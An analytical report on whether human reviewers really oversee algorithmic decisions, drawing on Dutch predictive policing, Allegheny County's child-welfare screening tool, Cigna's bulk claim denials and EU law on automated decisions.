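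The intelligence officers asked the developers for a tool that would show the reasons for each prediction. One officer said that even seeing the top three variables would help. The developers replied that the algorithm didn't easily show why it predicted something, and claimed that its mathematics probably went beyond human reasoning. They provided the list of variables but didn't say which ones had mattered for a given square.

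The developers could have listed what each variable added to *s*, because the model was a logistic regression, which computes *s* as a sum. Waardenburg and her co-authors conclude that the intelligence officers faced an impassable boundary because nobody can fully understand how a learning algorithm reaches its results, but this is unconvincing for the model they describe. Suppose a typical square has an *s* of −5, which gives a burglary probability of 0.7%. In another square, a very recent burglary adds 1.5, several others in the past two weeks add 0.8 and high house prices add 0.2. Together they raise *s* to −2.5 and the probability to 7.6%. Past burglaries account for nearly all of the increase, so Fred would recommend patrols.

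Such a list would have come close to answering Fred's question, though it has limits. When two variables rise and fall together, the model may divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily, and a variable that helps predict burglary doesn't necessarily cause it. The obstacle to providing the list seems to have been more organisational than mathematical. The developers worked in another building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year and didn't think the officers needed to know.

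Patrol officers were even further from the model. One recalled that they used to be told only that CAS showed an increased chance of burglary somewhere. Later, managers also wanted them to report at the end of a shift that they had been there, even if they had seen nothing.

### Corrections that the developers rejected

The intelligence officers sent corrections to the developers. They had noticed that CAS often predicted that burglaries would happen in the morning. When people come home from work to find that someone has broken in, the police report gives a range of possible times, such as 08:00 to 18:00. The intelligence officers worked out that CAS was probably using only the start of the range, and suggested another method. The developers answered that theirs was the only scientifically proven one.

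If the intelligence officers were right, the error was serious. If burglaries with this range were equally likely at any time between 08:00 and 18:00, only 40% of them would happen before noon, but the model would count all of them at 08:00. A patrol that came only in the morning would miss the other 60%. The developers couldn't have discovered the error by comparing predictions with the recorded start times, because both would contain the same mistake.

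Another intelligence officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries in a place where cars were not allowed. A developer insisted that the place was a parking area. Someone could have checked by visiting it, but Waardenburg doesn't report that anyone did.

In the hiring case, developers and experts at MultiCo's vendor revised their methods together, but here the intelligence officers did most of the learning. They learned a lot about police work and the data, while the developers believed that they could and should produce their predictions away from daily policing.

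### What officers leave out of their reports

For the chapter on data production, Waardenburg joined emergency-response officers on more than 100 shifts between September 2018 and April 2019. In an average nine-hour shift, the officers spent about two and a half hours responding to incidents and three hours writing reports about them. The software linked officers to every incident they were sent to, so their chiefs could see if a report was missing.

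Officers sometimes avoided incidents to avoid the paperwork. Bicycle thefts took a long time to write up, and when the control centre asked for someone to handle one at the end of a night shift, nobody answered. On one patrol, all the officers had marked themselves as unavailable when a call came in about men forcing a screaming girl into a car. The two officers Waardenburg was with were driving through the area but had no way of telling the control centre how close they were. By the time the control centre noticed they were nearby, they had driven past the location.

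Officers also kept some people out of the database because they thought a label would follow those people unfairly. If someone without a record stole something cheap, such as an energy drink, officers tried to persuade the shop to settle for a fine and a ban. Officers also changed some records to fit the software. One who found a banned man asleep on a station platform couldn't select "trespassing" until he changed the location to the waiting area.

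The officers knew that their reports could reach victims, judges and child-protection staff. Waardenburg doesn't establish whether they knew that police records also fed a crime-prediction system. She observes that they thought about how a report would affect the people involved, but not about how their choices affected the data. She argues that they should learn to consider the effect on the data, including when the data are used to train AI.

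Gaps in police reports probably affected CAS less than they might have affected a system that predicted shoplifting, because CAS concentrated on crimes that victims usually report, such as burglary and car theft. But the *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry in the government's Algorithm Register lists the reliance on reports as a disadvantage, since an area with no reports may still need more policing. The intelligence officers were badly placed to notice such gaps because they also checked predictions against police reports.

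### Was this oversight?

The intelligence officers were in the loop as Baum and Laux define it, since no prediction reached a manager without going through them. They also had real power over the outcome, because they could delete a prediction and managers rarely questioned their advice. But they failed to meet one of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, because they did not know enough to judge which predictions were wrong.

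A police team's local knowledge may have made up for some of this. *3 misverstanden over predictive policing*, from the Dutch police trade site Website voor de politie, stresses that the team, not the system, decides where officers go. Someone who knows that an area has no cars can reject a prediction of car burglary without understanding logistic regression. Because managers had ignored the full list, even a rough selection could make the predictions more useful, as long as it kept the best ones.

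However, some of the deletions look questionable. The intelligence officers removed burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before. But in an area that averages one burglary every two weeks, about 61% of weeks have none, assuming burglaries happen independently, so one week without a burglary is little reason to expect none the next. The model also already accounted for the time since the last burglary, so the officers counted the same evidence twice.

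The station could easily have tested its deletions, because victims report burglaries whether or not anyone has deleted a prediction. The intelligence officers could have kept a list of deleted predictions and compared later burglaries in those squares with burglaries in similar squares that CAS hadn't flagged. If the rates had been about the same, the officers would have been right to delete the predictions.

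Testing the predictions they kept would have been harder. If a patrol goes to a red square and nothing happens, the patrol may have deterred a burglar, or no burglar may have planned to come. To tell the difference, the police would have to leave a random share of the red squares without extra patrols. Waardenburg describes neither test.

Once the intelligence officers relied mainly on their own tool, they were no longer overseeing the algorithm. Their advice may have been better than its predictions, and it was easier for them to explain. But managers saw neither the figures nor the source, so the officers, who had started out as reviewers, now produced advice that nobody else checked. They also concealed the change, which kept managers and developers from learning that the system needed repair.

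### The end of the system

The police later used CAS throughout the country. *Predictive policing*, a paper on two Dutch systems, dates this to 2019 and calls it the world's first national deployment of predictive policing. According to the Algorithm Register, the police phased the system out from 1 December 2025, after an evaluation.

The justice minister explained the decision to parliament in March 2026, in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* (van Weel, 2026). He said that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear, partly because the effects of prevention are hard to measure. The criteria for the system no longer met current standards, and the police had concluded that fixing its shortcomings wasn't worth the effort.

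Waardenburg's study gives a reason to be cautious about the claim that CAS helped. Managers at her station also thought CAS was guiding their decisions, when most of the advice came from people using Excel. If this happened elsewhere, satisfied teams may have been crediting CAS with their own staff's work.

Van Weel also told parliament that the system's results never concerned a person, and that police action always required human judgement and further information. That is accurate for the map, but at Waardenburg's station the human judgement included adding suspects to the predictions, so the managers received advice about people.

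According to van Weel, the police adjusted the model several times over the years, partly because of concerns from outside. Amnesty International, for example, had warned that it could reinforce existing prejudices and that nobody could tell how it made its predictions. The police stopped using neighbourhood statistics such as income and household composition after 2022, though van Weel doesn't say whether the criticism prompted that change. The intelligence officers had worked with the predictions every week, but in Waardenburg's account none of their corrections changed the model.

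## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County: staff who override wrong scores

The Dutch intelligence officers often checked a prediction against the same police reports that the model had learned from. Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have a separate source of information: the person who calls because they are worried about a child. In August 2016 the county gave staff the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, an algorithm that uses government records to score families. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong for more than a year, which later allowed researchers to check whether staff had followed the wrong scores.

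### From a phone call to a decision

When a teacher or relative reports a concern, a call screener writes down the allegation, looks up the family in the county's databases and runs the tool to get a score. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. Regulations require an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, so the score can influence only decisions about other reports.

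*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool's first version, which the county used until November 2018. It combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did investigate. The models used demographic data and records of earlier child-welfare contact, crime, behavioural health and public assistance. Each gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score in the family.

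If any child had a foster care score of 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still decide not to investigate after documenting the reasons. Among the children whose cases were open to discretion, 29.3% scored high enough for this label.

Staff must decide whether the current allegation calls for an investigation, but the score predicts what will happen over two years. A family with a long history can therefore score 20 even if the caller describes neither abuse nor neglect, and a child with no history can score low while in immediate danger. Foster care is also the child-welfare system's own response, so a model trained on past placements partly predicts which families the system tends to separate.

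The score does correlate with harm. AUT, the Auckland university where the tool's developers work, reports in *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* that in a 2020 study, children with high scores were also considerably more likely to go to hospital for injury, abuse or self-harm.

### More than a year of wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most of the scores staff saw were right or nearly right, but some errors were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

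The data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those that left staff no choice. Staff investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the tool arrived, but they chose different ones. Among children whose correct score qualified for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. So staff had not simply ignored the tool; if they had, their resistance to its errors would have meant little.

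| What staff saw | What they should have seen | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory label | All cases with the label | 66% |
| Mandatory label | No label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or a lower score | About 30% |

Staff investigated children whose scores were misleadingly low about twice as often as other children with the same scores, so they were not following the scores blindly. Even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low, staff were about as likely to investigate a child who should have had the mandatory label as one who had it.

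The investigators' visits are a partial check on these decisions. Among the children scoring 11 to 15 whom staff chose to investigate, more than half of those with misleadingly low scores later received services, compared with 15% of the rest.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Below the top band, they investigated children with inflated scores about as often as children with correct ones. They also investigated 57% of the children who had the mandatory label by mistake, compared with an overall rate of 45%. The label may have led to investigations of some families who would otherwise have avoided them, although these children's correct scores were probably above average too.

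A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the model should have produced. A correctly calculated score could still be wrong about a child, and the study can't show how often staff noticed that. The wrong scores also weren't a random sample. A faulty zero could hide a family's history only if the family had one, and that history would have given staff who read the records a reason to investigate whatever the score. This supports the idea that the records protected staff from the errors, but it also means staff may have overridden many wrong scores without suspecting an error.

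### What staff knew that the tool did not

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result first to the information staff had besides the score. Staff heard the allegation and could still check the databases, where the history was correct even when the tool had read it as zero. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the doctors who gave up correct diagnoses after seeing wrong AI advice had little more than a recorded heart sound to consult.

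For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the hotline office in July 2021, observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors, and saw how staff used this information. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because it included a father's records, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but staff chose to investigate because the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative, whom the score didn't account for.

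Staff also asked why someone was calling. Repeated reports can raise a score, but screeners thought some came from separated parents reporting each other during a dispute. They also considered how old a problem was. One worker said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today", according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by some of the same researchers.

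These judgements sound sensible, but Kawakami and colleagues did not follow the children to see whether the screeners were right. A screener who dismisses a fifth report as spite could be leaving a child in danger. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found similar reasoning in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to extreme ones, and explained disagreements with the algorithm by saying that it put too much weight on history and lacked context. They were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. The algorithm always lacks some context, so staff can give this explanation whether their decision is good or bad.

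Experience was the second likely protection. When the tool arrived, staff already knew how to read the records and decide without a score. By 2021, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool, and another was unsure. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether newcomers would correct errors as well as their predecessors did. The county could reduce the risk by having new screeners work without scores for their first few months.

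Staff also had the authority to override mandatory labels. Supervisors overrode about a third of them in De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, and 21% in the data that Cheng and colleagues used, which run to May 2018. This authority gave staff causal power, and the information from the call gave them epistemic access, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. But only a supervisor could override a label, and doing so required written reasons, while accepting it did not. The extra work may help explain why more than half of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation.

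### Learning the tool by guessing its scores

Most of the staff Kawakami and colleagues met knew very little about how the tool worked. They remembered some training in how to run it, but few could recall anyone explaining which facts it used or how much each one counted, and one screener asked the interviewer about this. The county published documentation for the public but told staff little about the model because its designers and administrators feared that staff would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

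So staff experimented with the tool. Screeners read a family's history and bet on the score before running it, and colleagues discussed scores that made no sense to them. Some ran the tool twice, once with a family member left out, to see how much that person's records mattered. The secrecy was supposed to prevent staff from altering the inputs, but it encouraged them to do so, in this case to understand the score. Staff became fairly good at predicting scores but still saw some they couldn't explain.

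*Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection*, from the tool's developers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, gives a more favourable account, presenting the Allegheny tool as an example of human-centred design. There is some support for this, since the developers added the type of allegation to the model in 2018 because staff had asked for it. The Dutch intelligence officers got no such response to their corrections. However, the new categories were so broad that "Parent/Child Conflict" could describe an argument over homework or something much worse, and screeners had no way to enter which it was.

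De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the values it was using, since a screener who had just read about three earlier reports would notice if the display showed zero. They also warn that staff might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records. The county could get much of the benefit without that risk by having an analyst look for unusual clusters of disagreement between staff decisions and the tool's scores. A run of investigations into families with very low scores would have been a reason to check the database queries.

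### Racial disparities with and without staff

Black families in Allegheny County were more likely than white families to be investigated before the county adopted the tool. Cheng and colleagues asked whether staff reduced or increased the algorithm's racial disparities. They compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more, which the tool labels high risk. They used corrected scores so that disparities caused by the fault would not be attributed to the algorithm.

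| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

Staff using the tool had less than half the racial gap the tool would have produced alone. A threshold of 15 gives the tool one of its largest gaps, but staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every threshold Cheng and colleagues tried from 10 to 20. Staff disagreed with the tool in both directions, and even investigated some Black families it would have passed over and dropped some white families it would have flagged. Cheng and colleagues conclude that staff reduced the gap by considering the whole case and adjusting for the tool's limits.

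The change from before the tool is much smaller, at 2.3 percentage points, and the gap narrowed while staff investigated both groups more often. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who selected cases differently, found no rise in the overall rate. This comparison is therefore not good evidence that the tool brought much improvement.

Decisions with a smaller gap between groups are also not necessarily more accurate or fairer, because one group of children may need more help. The tool was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict. Cheng and colleagues reply that staff were trying to judge something else, such as immediate safety. That is a good reason not to grade staff on those outcomes, but it leaves the county without a clear way to tell when staff are wrong. Foster care placements and new reports are poor measures of whether a decision was right, because the decision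 to investigate influences both.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Hospital records give a more independent measure. Grimon and Mills used them in a trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county, reported in *Better Together?* (2025; results revised February 2026). From November 2020 to March 2022, they randomly assigned which households' scores staff could see. The trial included 4,681 children.

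Teams of about five social workers discussed each report until they agreed. Like Allegheny's tool, theirs predicted placement in foster care within two years. It did not use the current allegation, so staff always had important information that the score left out. They could ignore the score. Their notes recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Over the follow-up period, there were about 13 injury-related hospital admissions per 100 children when staff could see the score and 17 when they couldn't. That is 21% fewer, but the data are compatible with anything from about 43% fewer admissions to 2% more. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations, a result that just passed the usual test for statistical significance (*p* = 0.046). There was no clear change in new reports or removals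 from home.

With the tool, staff seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more children or shift towards children with high scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the tool. Children whom staff decided not to investigate also suffered less harm afterwards, though this difference was only marginally significant.

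Grimon and Mills suggest that the score directed teams' attention to other information. When teams had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether something in the family had changed. The benefits came mostly in complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. If so, staff could benefit from a score without following it, and how often they agree with a tool is a poor measure of its value.

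Grimon and Mills also argue that staff with the tool do better than the tool would alone. The law did not allow the algorithm to decide by itself, so the trial had no group that tested this, and they had to estimate the result. Under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, its estimated effect on harm to children was statistically indistinguishable from that of staff using it. The evidence for human review is stronger on equality, since letting the algorithm decide would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children.

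The trial suggests that the tool reduced investigations of low-scoring Black children, but it included only 170 Black children in all. Grimon and Mills have corrected a software error that made reductions in health disparities look highly significant in earlier drafts. The trial belongs to a research programme led in part by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool, so a replication by independent researchers would be valuable.

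### The critics and the county

A 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey found that 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). The paper also cites criticism that tools such as Allegheny's absorb the biases of a system that watches some families too closely. Families who use public services leave more records, which can bring them more scrutiny. The county removed public assistance data from the second version of the model, but records of earlier contact with child welfare can carry the same bias.

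Cheng and colleagues describe another worry, raised by the writer Virginia Eubanks and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, that a county short of money might one day let the tool decide by itself. Allegheny County's leaders reply that they use it only to support staff, never to fully automate decisions. The county also commissioned an impact evaluation, and *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that researchers did an ethical analysis before the tool was launched.

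The frequency of overrides supports the county's reply. But the mandatory label automatically sets the default for the highest scores, and staff can provide protection only if the county keeps employing people who have time to read the records.

The federal government has examined the tool for possible disability discrimination. According to Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), an advocacy newsletter's investigation, the inquiry has been open since 2022 and has produced no public findings. Staff would struggle to correct this kind of discrimination case by case. The first version of the tool used behavioural-health records, and a screener who doesn't know how much those records add to a score can't tell whether a parent's treatment for depression has raised it unfairly.

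The tool's second version was still in use when Cheng and colleagues published in 2022. In July 2026, Project Milk Carton described the federal inquiry as still open. Oregon stopped using its own tool after an Associated Press investigation into racial patterns. A federal programme is offering up to ten child-welfare agencies between $400,000 and $600,000 each to pilot predictive analytics, including for hotline decisions.

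## Health-insurance claims at Cigna: doctors who sign denials in bulk

Staff in Allegheny County could correct a wrong score because they had heard the caller and could read the family's records. At Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, doctors signed denials without opening the patient's file, according to a 2023 investigation by The Capitol Forum and the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, based on internal documents and interviews with former Cigna staff. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

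At that speed, 300,000 denials take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. The table shows how many full-time doctors Cigna would have needed for slower reviews, assuming each doctor works about 330 hours in two months.

| Average time per denial | Total time | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 15 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 76 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 hours | 152 |

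One Cigna medical director, a doctor who reviews claims, rejected 121,000 of them in the first two months of 2022. At the average speed, this would have taken her about 40 hours.

### From a mismatched code to a denial letter

The software is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". When doctors bill Cigna for a test, they enter one code for the test and another for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify each test. If the patient's diagnosis is on the list, the software approves payment without a doctor looking at the claim. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, who signs the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds.

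Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test in autumn 2021 because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill and called the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor ruled that it had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

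### Why a doctor had to sign

Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect this doctor to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use professional judgement. California's rule, quoted in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), is typical. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may deny a request for care because it isn't medically necessary. The provision doesn't specify how carefully they must consider the request.

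The requirement made denials expensive. Former executives said entering a claim, having a nurse screen it and sending it to a medical director could cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the development of PxDx, said it had been cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. With PxDx, a doctor still signed the denials, but most of the cost of getting the signature was gone.

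In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It had been paying for the test without review. Its staff estimated that using PxDx would let Cigna deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and Cigna added the test. If reviewing each claim properly had cost $200, Cigna would have lost money by denying them.

A rule that forced insurers to review every denial properly would therefore lead them to pay many small claims without examining them, including some for useless tests. Muney argues that everyone gains when insurers refuse to pay for unneeded care. But an insurer could ask the treating doctor for a missing diagnosis before denying the claim. This would cost less than a full review and resolve some mismatches without a denial.

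### How review became ritual sign-off

Cigna's doctors were in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because a denial needed their signature. However, the process gave them little chance to exercise judgement. They signed denials for 50 patients with one click, so they never had to decide on any patient individually. Without the file, they knew little more than that the software had found a mismatch. Former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

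Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who stopped to open a file would have cleared fewer cases. ProPublica doesn't report that anyone's pay depended on the scorecard, but doctors could have inferred from it that managers valued speed.

Few patients challenged their denials. Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal, and former employees said the company knew that many people would pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble of appealing. Most wrong denials would therefore never have been noticed.

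Automation bias does not explain this case well, because the doctors had almost no evidence besides the system's output to overlook. Training them to be more sceptical would have achieved little unless Cigna had also given them the files and the time to read them.

### What Cigna says

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete". In a July 2023 press release, Cigna (2023) blamed media misrepresentations for possible confusion about PxDx. Its fullest reply is a fact sheet in which Cigna makes the following points:

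- The software matches codes under published coverage policies. It has been in use for more than a decade and involves no algorithms, AI or machine learning.
- It covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests.
- Patients have already had the treatment, so nobody is denied care. Providers in Cigna's network shouldn't bill patients for claims that PxDx rejects.
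- The software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and its denials are less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.
- Providers can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code and get paid automatically, or they can appeal.
- Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, and other insurers use similar processes. At Cigna, medical directors also review mismatches and are available to discuss them with the treating doctor.
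- Savings go to Cigna's clients, such as employers, and medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

Much of this is consistent with the investigation. ProPublica also describes a fixed list, tests that cost a few hundred dollars and decisions made after treatment. Maya Miller, one of its reporters, confirmed to PBS that the system automatically approves some matching claims. A rule for comparing codes is an algorithm, but it isn't what most people mean by AI. The 94% figure comes from Cigna alone. Even if it is right, it concerns claims that no doctor needed to see and doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the other 6%.

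The claim that medical directors review the mismatches conflicts with the rest of the evidence. Muney said that the PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". Cigna can't easily call him a hostile source, because it quoted him in its motion to dismiss a lawsuit over PxDx (Cigna, 2024), where he explained that the process cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

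The comparison with Medicare is only partly right, because ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system blocks wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna's statement about savings is plausible for employers that pay their workers' claims themselves and hire Cigna to administer them. But Cigna also sells insurance, and Muney was certain that PxDx had increased the company's profits.

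### Two lawsuits about who decided

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and by June 2024 the case had six named plaintiffs. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the lawsuit continue. Some of the plaintiffs' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that doctors did decide, because they used PxDx to deny the claims. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

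At that stage Judge Drozd had to assume that most of the allegations were true, so his ruling doesn't establish how the doctors worked. He did consider evidence on whether PxDx had handled the plaintiffs' insurance claims. Cigna submitted a sworn statement that PxDx denials always produce a separate letter, and that no such letter existed for three of the six plaintiffs, including the lead plaintiff, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whose claim was for an ultrasound. The plaintiffs offered no evidence to contradict this, and Drozd found that PxDx had not handled those three patients' claims. He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' legal claims for unpaid benefits but allowed them to amend their complaint.

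In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the PxDx process to decide whether some services were medically necessary. By August 2026, the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) listed only two plaintiffs. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the plaintiffs planned to ask in October for permission to sue on behalf of a larger class. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

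A case against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, is partly about whether managers limited staff's judgement by pressing them to keep to an AI program's predictions. The program, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises the allegation that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the program to deny coverage in breach of patients' insurance agreements.

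Such pressure can make review a formality even if staff have plenty of time and a full file. Suppose the program predicts 20 days and managers expect staff to stay within 5% of the prediction. A case worker who thinks the patient needs 26 days can add only one day without missing the target, however long she studies the file.

Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that UnitedHealth had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs say the AI program overrode physicians, while UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial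 case*. Those documents could show what managers told staff to do.

### What newer rules add

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so it applies largely regardless of whether matching codes counts as AI. Software may not deny care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make that decision after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. Regulators can inspect the software, and insurers must periodically review its performance, but the law sets no minimum time that a clinician must spend on each case.

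Other states have chosen different safeguards. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent judgement, which should rule out signing 50 at once. Arizona sets no minimum review time either. Texas's SB 815 bars automated systems from making denials, even in part, and lets the insurance commissioner audit how companies use them. Maryland's HB 820 requires insurers to review their tools at least quarterly and report whether they used them in denials. State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, even if an insurer such as Cigna administers the plan.

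Federal rules that took effect in 2024 require Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans at issue in the UnitedHealth case, to have a physician or other professional with relevant expertise review a medical-necessity denial before issuing it. The decision must be based on the individual patient's circumstances. Federal guidance lets plans use software to predict how long someone will need care, but they may not end care based on the prediction alone. The government can audit the plans, but it sets no minimum review time.

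A minimum review time would be easy to enforce, but clinicians could meet it just by waiting. Requiring insurers to record which documents a clinician opened would be more useful, because a regulator could then see when someone had denied claims without opening the files.

### How to detect ritual sign-off

Time per case is most informative when it is very short. If a proper review takes five minutes, Cigna's doctors could have properly reviewed at most 1,200 of the 300,000 denials in 100 hours, or 0.4%. However, a few seconds may be enough for a simple check, such as whether a bill is a duplicate. A long average is harder to interpret, since a file can stay open while the reviewer is at lunch.

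A reviewer who never overrides the software may be signing automatically, or the software may be right. A higher override rate can also mislead. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed denials are wrong. A careful reviewer overturns 60 of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. Another reviewer, told to overturn 6%, picks 60 at random and corrects only about six of the wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 6%, but the careful reviewer corrects about ten times as many errors.

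Successful appeals provide evidence from outside the original review. In May 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote to Cigna about the high rate of successful appeals against PxDx decisions (Axios, *AI lawsuits spread to health*, 2023). She suggested that patients were paying for care Cigna should have covered.

The reversal rate among people who appeal may not apply to everyone else, though. If 5% of 300,000 patients appeal and 60% of them win, the insurer reverses 9,000 denials. That is most of the appeals but only 3% of the denials, so critics and the insurer can each cite a figure that favors them. Nobody has checked the other 285,000 denials, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 3% to 98%.

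A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless, because the patient may have supplied new information. If a provider corrects a diagnosis code and Cigna pays, the original denial may have been reasonable given the information it had. But if Cigna records such a case as a resubmission instead of an appeal, the case won't count toward its reversal rate. Failed appeals are not conclusive either, as van Terheyden's first one shows.

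A regulator could estimate how many denials were wrong by having independent doctors review the full files for a random sample of denials, including ones that nobody appealed. If the doctors found 30 errors in 300 denials, the true error rate would probably be between about 7% and 14%. The regulator could also compare the doctors' findings with what the original reviewers could see, which would show whether those reviewers had overlooked evidence or never had it.

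## European law: what the rules require of human oversight, and whether it works

Judge Drozd doubted that Cigna's doctors were deciding anything when they merely pressed a button. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar problem with banks that refuse loans because of a credit score. EU data protection law restricts important decisions made by software alone, so a company may have to show that a person really decided. The EU's newer AI Act sets out what people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. Neither law sets a minimum number of errors that overseers must catch.

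### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

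A company that meets these conditions can therefore let software refuse people and offer human review afterwards. The reviewer is not in the loop, because the refusal takes effect without them, and they see only the cases of people who complain. Cigna, for example, expected about 5% of patients to appeal.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. A woman identified as OQ had been refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the company what data it held on her and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

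The CJEU disagreed. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Software produced the score, which met the second condition. For the third, they relied on the referring German court's finding that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low. The court concluded that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it is already an automated decision.

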